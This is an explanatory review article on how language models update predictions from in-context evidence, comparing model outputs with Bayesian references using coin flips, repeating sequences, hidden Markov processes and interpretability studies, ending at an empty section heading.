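# How language models update beliefs: inferring hidden patterns from simple sequences

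## Hidden patterns, beliefs and Bayes' rule

Belief updating in a language model is the change in its predictions as the prompt supplies more evidence about a hidden fact, such as a patient's illness or a user's taste in films. To test whether the predictions change by the right amount, researchers usually choose a simpler hidden fact, such as the bias of a coin or the rule behind a string of 0s and 1s. In these cases, probability theory determines the correct prediction after every flip or symbol. This prediction, computed from the known process, is the Bayesian reference, and researchers can compare the model's prediction with it.

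Psychologists did much the same with people in the 1960s. Their subjects watched poker chips being drawn from one of two bags with different colour mixtures and, after each chip, estimated which bag was being used. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to language models.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. During pretraining, the first phase of training on a large body of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to lower a penalty called cross-entropy. This is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner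 and Abend, 2025) classes this as distribution estimation, since the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the process that generated the text.

In-context learning is a second kind of adaptation, and it happens after training. If a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a capable model will usually supply the French. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes training and in-context learning as two loops, an idea that goes back to the paper introducing OpenAI's GPT-3. The outer loop is ordinary training, which changes the weights. The inner loop adapts the model to the examples in the prompt without changing the weights. A coin-flip experiment is a simple case of the inner loop, since the model learns about the coin only from the flips in the prompt.

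### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The hypothesis space is the set of possibilities a learner considers, here every value of θ. The prior is the probability the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing evidence, and a uniform prior treats all values of θ alike. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. For a particular sequence of eight heads and two tails, the likelihood is θ⁸(1 − θ)². This is about 0.0067 for a coin with θ = 0.8 and 0.0010 for a fair coin, so the sequence is nearly seven times as likely with the biased coin.

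Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence, and the sum runs over the whole hypothesis space (for the coin, the sum becomes an integral). The result is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence.

To predict the next flip, an observer averages the probability of heads under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypothesis's posterior probability. The result is called the posterior predictive probability. With a uniform prior, the probability of heads after k heads in n flips is (1 + k)/(2 + n). Eight heads in ten flips give (1 + 8)/(2 + 10) = 0.75, which is slightly below the raw frequency of 0.8, as if the observer had already seen one extra head and one extra tail. After 80 heads in 100 flips, the two extra flips have little effect,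 and the prediction is 0.79.

Someone who has handled a lot of coins might start with a stronger prior, equivalent to having already seen fifty heads and fifty tails. Seeing eight heads in ten flips would then raise their predicted probability of heads only to 58/110, or about 0.53. Both observers have updated correctly. Whether a model is wrong to answer 0.53 therefore depends on the prior, so experiments on coins have to establish which prior the prompt made reasonable.

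### A rule that repeats

Suppose a string of 0s and 1s came from either a fair coin or a machine that repeats 001 forever, and the machine has a prior probability of 1/1000. The string 001001001 has likelihood 1 under the machine hypothesis and (1/2)^9 = 1/512 under the coin hypothesis.

A fair coin produces every string of nine flips with the same probability, however irregular the string looks. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with eight flips. Most people think TTHTHHTH looks more random than a head followed by seven tails, but a fair coin produces each with probability 1/256. A regular string is suspicious because some other hypothesis gives it a much higher probability than the fair coin does.

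| Matching symbols seen | Likelihood under the coin | Posterior of "repeat 001" | Probability of the symbol the rule requires next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.008 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 1/512 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 1/4,096 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 1/32,768 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last column is the posterior predictive. After nine symbols the machine has posterior 0.34 and would certainly produce a 0 next, while the coin has posterior 0.66 and would produce a 0 half the time, so the predicted probability of a 0 is 0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.67.

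Each matching symbol doubles the odds in favour of the machine, which begin at 1 to 999. Doubling the odds barely changes a probability near 0 but greatly changes one near a half. For the first six symbols, a correct observer therefore behaves almost like someone who has noticed no pattern, but after twelve the observer is 90 per cent sure of the next symbol. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, express the same point in logarithms, with log posterior odds equal to log prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. When evidence arrives steadily, the log odds rise in a straight line and the probability follows an S-shaped curve. A smaller prior shifts the curve to the right without flattening it. With a prior of one in a million, the probability reaches a half at about the twentieth symbol instead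 of the tenth.

Correct updating can be even more abrupt than a sudden switch in a model's predictions, so such a switch is not a sign of bad updating. If one wrong symbol follows fifteen right ones, the machine's posterior probability falls to zero, because the machine could never have produced that symbol, and the prediction drops from 0.99 to 0.5 in a single step.

The 2023 paper also raises the possibility that a model picks the most probable hypothesis and predicts from that alone. In this example, such a model's prediction would stay at 0.50 through the ninth symbol and jump to 1 at the tenth, where averaging goes from 0.67 to 0.75. The paper cites sharp transitions in GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, as evidence for such selection. But averaging also produces a steep stretch in the column above, so steepness alone is weak evidence for selection.

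### Frequencies, rules and hidden states

Estimating how often a coin lands heads only requires counting. Coin flips are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order, so the two numbers k and n contain all the information the flips provide about θ. The estimate approaches the true value gradually and keeps shifting slightly as more flips arrive. Finding the deterministic rule behind a repeating string, by contrast, depends entirely on order. Shuffling 001001001 destroys the pattern but leaves the counts unchanged. Confidence in a rule can become nearly complete within a dozen symbols, but a single exception is enough to eliminate it.

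Tracking a hidden state is more complicated because the state can change. For example, a dealer might have two coins, one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time and another that does so 20 per cent of the time, and secretly swap them before one flip in ten on average. After each flip, the observer applies Bayes' rule as before. Before the next flip, the observer must also allow for a possible swap, which moves the belief part of the way back towards a half. This adjustment keeps the posterior for the heads-heavy coin from rising above about 0.96, however long a run of heads lasts. Two tails in a row after a long run of heads then lower it to 0.28.

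Giving less weight to older flips is therefore correct for the dealer but wrong for a single coin of fixed bias. Whether this habit counts as sound updating depends on the task, so results from one kind of task may not apply to another.

### Three ways to read a model's belief

Bayes' rule gives a probability, but the corresponding probability is harder to obtain from a model because a model can express probabilities in several ways.

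One measure of a model's belief is the token probability. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reads the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word directly from the model's output, combining the probabilities of a word's pieces if the vocabulary splits it, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The paper reports that sampling answers and counting them was unreliable. Samanta and colleagues instead offer lettered options and read the probability of each letter, rotating the order because models tend to favour certain positions.

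A stated probability is a number the model writes when asked how likely heads is, or how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. The remaining readout is a choice, such as calling heads or tails, taking or refusing a bet, or deciding whether to order a medical test. A choice shows only which side of some threshold the belief lies on. For example, an agent who is 75 per cent sure of heads and wants to be right as often as possible should call heads every time.

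Two measures show how far any such readout is from the reference. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give each outcome, and it runs from 0 to 1. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), is the average extra cross-entropy loss from predicting with q when outcomes follow p. If the reference is 0.75 for heads and the model gives 0.90, the total variation distance is 0.15 and the KL divergence, in natural logarithms, is 0.09. If the model gives 0.999, they are 0.25 and 1.17, so KL divergence penalizes near-certainty much more heavily than total variation distance does.

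Wagner and Abend argue that we should expect the readouts to differ, because training gives them different targets. For a coin that favours heads, a model that imitates text will reproduce what people tend to write about coins, which leans towards "heads" anyway. A model tuned to give the best answer should put all its probability on heads. Only an explicit report has the coin's actual bias as its target. How a program selects the token also matters. In the example in *Heads or Tails* (2025), always taking the most probable token turns a slight lean towards heads into "Heads" on every call.

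Experiments show that a model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. It answered A in effectively all of 200 calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Tuning a model to follow instructions seems to be part of the cause. Across the successive training stages of OLMo-2, an open model, the average total variation distance from the target rose from 0.24 to 0.44. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports a larger mismatch in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which put probability 0.678 on "Heads" for a coin whose stated chance of heads was 0.005. The prompts in these tests stated the distribution, so the models had nothing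 to infer, yet a researcher who looked only at token probabilities would still have recorded a badly wrong belief.

Wagner and Abend recommend using stated probabilities, but Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They showed models records of 64 coin flips with varying shares of heads, then measured how closely the next-token probability and the stated estimate each followed that share, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for following it fully. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the next-token probability scored 0.74 and the stated estimate 0.02. When the prompt gave the rate in words instead, the next-token probability scored 0.01 and the stated estimate reflected the rate. The stated estimates of larger models did follow the flips, scoring 0.97 in Qwen3.8-27B.

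A belief has a weight, the amount of evidence behind it, as well as a value. One head in two flips and twenty in forty both give a prediction of 0.5, but a further head moves the first prediction to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51, so a single prediction does not reveal the weight. Li and colleagues also studied this weight. They gave six models either a record of 64 flips or a summary of its counts, picked cases where the stated estimates agreed, and added the same sixteen new flips. The two forms are identical evidence for an ideal observer, but in five of the six models the estimates diverged. Matching the reference at one moment is therefore a weaker test than continuing to match it as evidence is added.

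*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that disagree over whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated for factual answers. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. The paper finds that which type is better calibrated can change with the measuring procedure, even for the same answers.

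### Whether the number is a belief

Much of the literature uses the word "belief" in a minimal sense. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how far models defer to their users' opinions, uses it for the probability estimates a model gives when prompted, without assuming anything about internal states. This definition is enough for scoring an answer against Bayes' rule.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set a stricter standard, under which it is useful to say a model has a belief if one hidden number predicts what it will do across many different questions. In each of three areas (kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments), they asked a range of models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases. Some questions asked for probabilities and others for decisions, including bets at set odds. They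 inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers, then used it to predict the rest. For strong models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and in the best models a single stated probability provided over 90 per cent of that predictive power. The predictions were much worse for weak models, whose willingness to act also changed when the same decision was presented as a bet.

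Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether the probability a model states for a medical diagnosis reflects everything it has gathered about the patient. If it does, also knowing the model's decision should not help anyone predict the true diagnosis. Knowing the decision did help, so the decisions carried information that the stated probabilities left out, though only a little in the strongest models.

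For strong models, then, a stated probability is a fair measure of whatever guides their behaviour. Many coin experiments use small open models because their token probabilities are available, and for these models the result can depend on how the probability is measured. In either case, whether the models believe their conclusions remains an open philosophical question. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, points out that a scientist can calculate correctly from a theory she thinks is false, so correct updating does not by itself show that anyone or anything believes the conclusion.

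### Four explanations of failure

When a model's predictions differ from the reference, researchers offer four main explanations. The mildest is that the model has a poor prior, such as a built-in bias towards heads, but updates roughly as it should, so enough evidence will correct its predictions. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* defends this explanation.

Another view is that models update incorrectly. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models violated the martingale property, which says that the expected next prediction equals the present one. Any Bayesian learner satisfies this property on exchangeable data. A single answer rarely distinguishes a faulty update from a poor prior. A model that gives a 0.53 probability of heads after eight heads in ten flips might have the experienced coin-handler's prior, or it might respond too weakly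 to the data. More flips distinguish the two. With that prior, the prediction should reach 0.65 after 80 heads in 100 flips and 0.77 after 800 in 1,000, so a model that stays near 0.53 has some other problem.

The third explanation is that the model may not weigh hypotheses at all. It may be continuing a kind of sequence that was common in its training text, or repeating nearby text in the prompt. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) contrasts a Bayesian reasoner that accumulates evidence about hidden structure with a pattern-matcher that copies recent tokens. The two can make the same predictions for a long time on a sequence like 001001001, because copying continues it correctly.

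Last, the model may have too little computation before it must answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models across families and release years failed at accurate Bayesian inference when they answered without first writing out intermediate steps. When they wrote out the steps, they set up the likelihoods and Bayes' rule correctly, and most of the remaining errors were arithmetic slips.

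## The view that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference

Blaming a wrong prediction on a poor prior only makes sense if the model's updates are roughly right. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into a language model, and the best reason to expect something like it comes from the loss that training minimises. An example with two coins shows how this works.

### What the training loss rewards

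Suppose a network trains on an enormous set of unlabelled records of coin flips, half from a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time and half from one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. Among the records that begin with a head, four fifths come from the heads-heavy coin, so a second head follows in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of them. Predicting a 0.68 chance of heads after a first head gives an average cross-entropy of 0.627, in natural logarithms. Predicting 0.8, as if the coin were certainly the heads-heavy one, gives 0.667, and predicting 0.5, as if both coins were still equally likely, gives 0.693. The prediction with the lowest cross-entropy is exactly the posterior predictive of an observer who gives each coin a prior of a half, although the training procedure doesn't refer to priors or hypotheses.

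Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, state the general result. Suppose training draws a task θ at random, shows some examples c from that task, and then asks for the answer y to a new input x. The predictor with the lowest average cross-entropy is

q*(y | x, c) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | c) dθ

The proof is short. For any context, the best prediction is the frequency with which each answer follows that context, and in a mixture of tasks that frequency is the average on the right. The prior in p(θ | c) is each task's share of the training data. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, conclude that in-context learning is a predictable result of ordinary pretraining, and that a model's performance on any task in a prompt depends mathematically on the whole collection of tasks in its training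 data. Experiments cited in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) similarly indicate that the diversity of the training tasks determines which prior a network follows.

Because the result holds for any architecture, it identifies the best predictor but doesn't show that a real network reaches it after a finite amount of training. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) measured the remaining distance, or "Bayes gap", in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The gap generally shrank with more pretraining prompts and longer contexts, and it was below 0.01 on a thousand test prompts.

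### A prompt as evidence about a concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the first theoretical account of this kind, when it was still unclear how GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples. Their model of pretraining uses hidden Markov models, which move randomly among hidden states and emit symbols as they go. Each move depends only on the current state. The dealer who secretly swaps two coins is an example with two hidden states.

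Each document begins with a random draw of a latent concept from a prior. The concept fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which generates the document's tokens. One concept might be short biographies, in which a name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation. The concept stays the same throughout a document, so a network that infers it from the early sentences will predict the later ones better.

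Now take a prompt that gives Einstein's nationality, then Gandhi's, and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The examples are evidence about the concept, much as flips are evidence about a coin, and a network that has learned the pretraining distribution will predict

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Each example moves the posterior towards the concept that best explains the prompt. Once that concept has nearly all the weight, the average is practically that concept's prediction, without a separate step to select the task.

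The difficulty is that a prompt is not a normal document. In a biography, an occupation follows the nationality, whereas in the prompt another person's name does. Every join between examples is therefore an improbable transition, which might count as evidence for some wrong concept. Xie and colleagues show that inference survives these joins if the prompt's concept is distinguishable, meaning that for every rival concept θ

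Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here θ* is the prompt's concept and the sum runs over the k tokens of one example. The left side is the average evidence one example gives against the rival, and the right side bounds the misleading evidence from the joins. If the inequality holds, each rival's likelihood relative to θ* shrinks exponentially as examples are added. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding joins. If a rival is too similar to θ* to rule out, its predictions are also similar, and the extra error falls roughly as 1/k.

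The theorem also requires several other conditions. The prompt's concept must belong to the pretraining family, and the prior must give weight to the whole family. The separator between examples, such as a new line, must not be much more typical of one concept than of another, and each example must begin roughly as text after a separator does. Every transition between hidden states must be possible under the prompt's concept. The analysis also assumes that the network has fitted the pretraining distribution exactly. Under these conditions, the network's top answer converges on the correct top answer as the number of examples grows without limit. The guarantee covers only the top answer, so a network that gave the right answer a probability of 0.55 where the reference gave it 0.95 would still satisfy it.

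To test whether real networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial language called GINC, with five concepts and about ten million tokens of training text. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept. It also failed when the data had random transitions, so exposure to many token combinations was not enough.

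Some results fit the theory less well. With 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 12-layer transformer answered 81 per cent of prompts correctly and a 16-layer one 85 per cent, although their losses on held-out text were the same. An LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time into a fixed-size memory, answered 96 per cent correctly. Reordering the same four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent. Reordering changes the joins between examples, so it can slightly affect even an ideal observer's predictions, but swings that large look more like imperfect learning. The network failed entirely on prompts drawn from five new concepts outside the pretraining family.

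### Small transformers against exact posteriors

A correct top answer is weak evidence of a correct belief, so Agarwal and colleagues compared a network's full predictions with posteriors they could calculate exactly, using tasks they call Bayesian wind tunnels. Their main measure uses entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a prediction, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes. They averaged the absolute difference between the network's entropy and the exact entropy over all positions.

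In the first task, a hidden one-to-one mapping links 20 inputs to 20 outputs. The network sees input–output pairs one at a time, without repeats, and predicts the output for the next input. All unused outputs are equally likely, so after sixteen pairs the correct entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, far too many to memorise. The entropy of a 2.67-million-parameter transformer's predictions differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average. However, a network could match the exact value just by learning never to repeat an output, which makes the result less impressive.

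The second task is harder to solve by a shortcut, because each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols, and the correct belief depends on the order of all the symbols so far. Over 20 steps, the length used in training, the transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits. It rose to 0.0125 bits over 30 steps and 0.029 over 50. A network of similar size without attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions, had an error of about 0.4 bits at both 20 and 50 steps. The transformer's error grew smoothly past step 20, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned a reusable update rather than a calculation tied to 20 positions.

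The smallest of these numbers calls for caution because the precision evidently depends on details of set-up and training. In a separate comparison of architectures, a transformer of nearly the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on the same task. Each sequence also opened with a header encoding the hidden Markov model's probabilities, so the network had to track the hidden state but did not have to discover the process. Agarwal and colleagues therefore limit their claim to filtering (tracking a changing state) and elimination, and exclude the general problem of choosing between kinds of process.

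Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) took on that problem in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*. In their first experiment, a mapping on the numbers 0 to 15 is equally likely to be a rotation or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. A rotation adds the same constant to every input and wraps round at 16. There are only 16 rotations but about 2 × 10¹³ one-to-one mappings, so a few input-output pairs that fit the same rotation are strong evidence for a rotation. The first pair is uninformative, since some rotation always fits it. A second pair that fits the same rotation raises the posterior probability of a rotation from 0.5 to 0.94, and a third raises it to 0.995.

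A small transformer learned to follow this posterior fairly closely when the symbols kept their meanings. It failed when the researchers scrambled the symbols anew for every sequence, even though they supplied a key to the scrambling. They also tried other structures, including mappings that swap symbols in pairs. The table gives the average entropy errors in bits.

| What the network had to distinguish | Symbols with stable meanings | Symbols scrambled for every sequence |
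|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant, or an arbitrary mapping | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplying by a constant, or an arbitrary mapping | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Swapping in pairs, or an arbitrary mapping | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Swapping in pairs, or cycling in threes | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Multiplying and then adding, or an arbitrary mapping | 1.11 | – |

An ideal Bayesian observer with the key would do equally well in both columns. The transformer does so only for structures it can detect by matching symbols, without arithmetic. Increasing its size did not help, as a network with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits on scrambled rotations. Unfamiliar symbols were not themselves the problem, because the error fell to 0.009 bits when the scrambling stayed the same throughout training. Separate networks could learn to read the key perfectly, but one that had to read it and then do the addition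 got only 18.6 per cent of answers right.

These failures occurred on exactly the mixture the networks were trained on, so training did not find the Bayesian prediction even though it had the lowest possible loss. The argument from the loss is therefore a good reason to look for Bayesian behaviour in a trained network, but the network may have learned something easier instead.

### Where a network holds its beliefs

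Other researchers have looked inside the network for the posterior itself. If a process has three hidden states, a belief about them is three probabilities that sum to 1, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state. When a new token x arrives, the belief η moves to

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and the denominator rescales the result to sum to 1. For some processes, the points reachable in this way form an intricate fractal.

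In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Mess3, a process of this kind. They recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to, and used linear regression to look for the correct beliefs there. A plane in the 64-dimensional stream reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs as a check, the picture collapsed to a point in the middle, so the method does not produce a fractal regardless of the data.

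The second process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Several distinct beliefs about this process lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had evidently kept information about later tokens, although it was trained only to predict the next one.

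How it calculates these beliefs is less obvious. The formula above is recursive, since each belief requires the one before, but attention handles all earlier positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the compromise in a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Attention starts from the belief an observer would hold without evidence, then adds an independent correction for each token:

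belief ≈ P(state) + Σₛ [P(state | token at s) − P(state)]

The dealer with two coins shows where this is accurate and where it fails. A single head raises the probability of the heads-heavy coin from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of +0.3, and a single tail gives a correction of −0.3. Because the dealer might swap coins before each flip, every later flip multiplies earlier corrections by 0.8. A head followed by a tail gives 0.5 + 0.24 − 0.3 = 0.44, close to the exact answer of 0.42. Two heads give 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.3 = 1.04, which is too large to be a probability, while the exact answer is 0.92.

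In the trained network, attention weights fell off exponentially with distance, at the rate the theory predicts for Mess3. The next part of the layer, which processes each position separately, then transformed the sums into nearly the correct geometry. The theory also predicts that a single attention head (a unit that computes one set of attention weights) will fail on some versions of Mess3. In these versions, the hidden state changes so often that a token's correction should flip sign with each step, but attention weights cannot be negative. One head captured the beliefs only partly, and adding a second fixed the problem. These results are good evidence that small transformers approximate Bayes' rule by a specific, recognisable shortcut. The work covers only one family of processes, though, and Piotrowski and colleagues note that it leaves out much of what makes natural language complicated.

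### A Bayesian curve for learning from examples

It is possible to test the Bayesian view without opening the network, by checking whether performance improves with more examples along the curve that Bayes' rule predicts. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived such a curve. After n examples of a task, the expected probability of the next correct example is

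p(n) = [(P⁺)^(Kn+1) ρ⁺ + (P⁻)^(Kn+1) ρ⁻] / [(P⁺)^(Kn) ρ⁺ + (P⁻)^(Kn) ρ⁻]

This is the posterior predictive for two hypotheses. ρ⁺ is the prior of the task that the examples come from, and ρ⁻ is the prior of everything else. P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of a correct example under each hypothesis, and K is the amount of evidence one example provides.

Suppose P⁺ is 0.9, P⁻ is 0.3, K is 1 and the right task has a prior of 1 per cent. The predicted probability is 0.31 with no examples and 0.57 after four. Each example triples the odds on the right task, so cutting the prior a hundredfold delays learning by only about four examples. Cutting P⁺ has a more lasting effect, because the predicted probability can never rise above it.

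Arora and colleagues used this difference to study post-training, the training that follows pretraining. They trained small models on GINC's five processes, post-trained them on just one, and fitted the curve again. Modest post-training moved the prior sharply towards the favoured process but barely changed the probabilities the models gave to examples of the others. The models were less likely to assume those other processes but could still learn them from examples. With more post-training, those probabilities fell too, though more slowly in larger models. Instruction tuning had a similar effect on Llama 3.1 8B, lowering the prior on behaviour it discouraged without making that behaviour harder to learn from examples. In coin experiments too, an instruction-tuned model may have a more lopsided prior than the pretrained model it came from.

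A good fit is only partial evidence that a model is doing Bayesian inference. On GINC, a logistic curve with no Bayesian content fitted the full data slightly better than the Bayesian curve, with a normalised error of 0.0268 against 0.0279. The Bayesian curve was better at forecasting the rest of the data from the first 5 per cent, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the best alternative, a power law. Its fitted priors were also roughly equal across the five processes, as they were in the training data, and a curve that merely had the right shape would not be expected to recover them. However, the derivation treats all examples of a task as identical, and the free parameter K absorbs any consistent tendency to update too little or too much, so a model could follow the curve well while learning from each example at half the proper rate.

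### From small transformers to general models

Most of this evidence comes from networks trained on the same kind of task they were later tested on. A general language model is trained on text, where real records of coin flips are mixed with textbook exercises and sequences that people made up to look random. A model could therefore make perfect Bayesian predictions about text and still differ from the Bayesian reference for a coin.

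The loss argument is also weakest for unusual prompts. Training minimises an average, so a network can handle a very rare kind of text badly with almost no increase in its average loss. The two GINC transformers with equal loss but unequal accuracy on prompts are a small example. Another problem is that nobody can write down the prior of a model trained on the web. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) can compare transformers' losses with exact Bayesian losses on the same sequences only because the training prior is fully specified.

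Evidence from more realistic settings is mixed. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking prose while an added signal pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions, switching at random. A transformer trained from scratch on this prose partly tracked which direction was active. A linear readout matched the exact posterior with an R² of 0.49 and identified the right direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the writing model.

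In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open general models long strings from hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear readouts recovered the correct beliefs with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. Overwriting the encoded belief with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse, so the models were using the encoded belief. This is the strongest sign so far that the geometry carries over to models that never trained on such processes. But the researchers had chosen processes that the models predict well. The models' predictions were also typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that sees only the last few symbols, so much of what the models had inferred did not reach their output.

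Claims about geometry in general models need care. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) reports correlations of 0.65 to 0.80 between production models' uncertainty and exact posteriors, a far looser standard than agreement to a hundredth of a bit. Predictions that always moved half as far as they should could still correlate perfectly with the correct ones. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how internal features that each cover a different range of contexts can form a triangle even though the model encodes no mixture of beliefs. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that language models' representations of posteriors are curved, so linear readouts may misdescribe them. Whether this extends to broader natural-language settings remains open.

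Dalal and colleagues made the most direct comparison by giving their pair-swapping task to five general models released in 2024 and 2025. The models became more certain as evidence accumulated and moved towards the right kind of mapping. GPT-4o's entropy was off from the exact value by 0.60 bits, about 55 times the error of the small transformer trained for the task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly smaller entropy error, but its implied probability that the mapping swapped pairs was off by 0.50 on average.

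The researchers warn against taking the factor of 55 literally, because they could see only the five most probable tokens from some models and estimated probabilities from 20 samples for others. The comparison also depends on the reference's prior. The researchers specified in the prompt that the mapping was one-to-one but did not mention pair-swapping, while the reference gave pair-swapping a prior of a half. After five pairs, two of which confirm a swap, the reference reaches 0.996. An observer who began with a prior of one in a thousand would have reached only about 0.2, even after updating correctly on every pair.

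## The view that the updates break the rules of Bayesian learning

The pair-swapping comparison shows that whether a model is judged Bayesian can depend heavily on the prior of the reference it is compared with. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) avoided this dependence by testing for the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner satisfies on exchangeable data, whatever its prior. The models they tested often violated it, and they concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

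### A test that works for any prior

In symbols, exchangeability requires that

P(Z₁ = z₁, …, Zₙ = zₙ) = P(Z₁ = z_σ(1), …, Zₙ = z_σ(n)) for every reordering σ

Flips of a single coin qualify, even when nobody knows its bias and each head makes another more likely, but flips from the dealer who secretly swaps coins do not, because heads and tails tend to come in runs.

The martingale property concerns predictions about different future flips:

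P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k ≥ 1

Given the same evidence, heads must be as likely on the hundredth flip from now as on the next one. Exchangeable data always satisfy this requirement, because swapping the next flip with a later one does not change the sequence's probability. Equivalently, the learner's expected prediction after the next flip must equal its present prediction.

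Suppose a learner with a uniform prior has seen one head, so its prediction for heads is 2/3. Another head would raise the prediction to 3/4, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. The expected prediction after the next flip is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as the current one. The experienced coin-handler, whose prediction is 58/110 after eight heads in ten flips, will move to 59/111 or 58/111, and the weighted average is again 58/110.

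A different learner might also predict heads with probability 2/3 after one head, but move to 0.8 after a second head and 0.5 after a tail. By its own probabilities, its expected prediction after the next flip is 0.70, which is higher than its current 2/3. No prior over coins of fixed bias can justify this expected increase.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse for exchangeability. Under mild conditions, anyone whose predictions treat the flips as exchangeable predicts exactly as a Bayesian learner would with some prior over the coin's bias. The martingale property is weaker. A learner that always moves its prediction a fifth of the way towards the latest flip satisfies it, but its predictions depend on the order of the flips. Starting from 0.5, it reaches 0.48 after a head and then a tail, and 0.52 after a tail and then a head. Failing the martingale test is therefore more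 informative than passing it.

Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to show why violating the martingale property matters in practice. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a model to generate the other 50, to help decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model violates the property, its forecast for a given patient depends on whether it generates that patient's result first or last. They call this "introspective hallucination" because the model's forecast shifts on average when its own output is added to its input.

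### What the tests found

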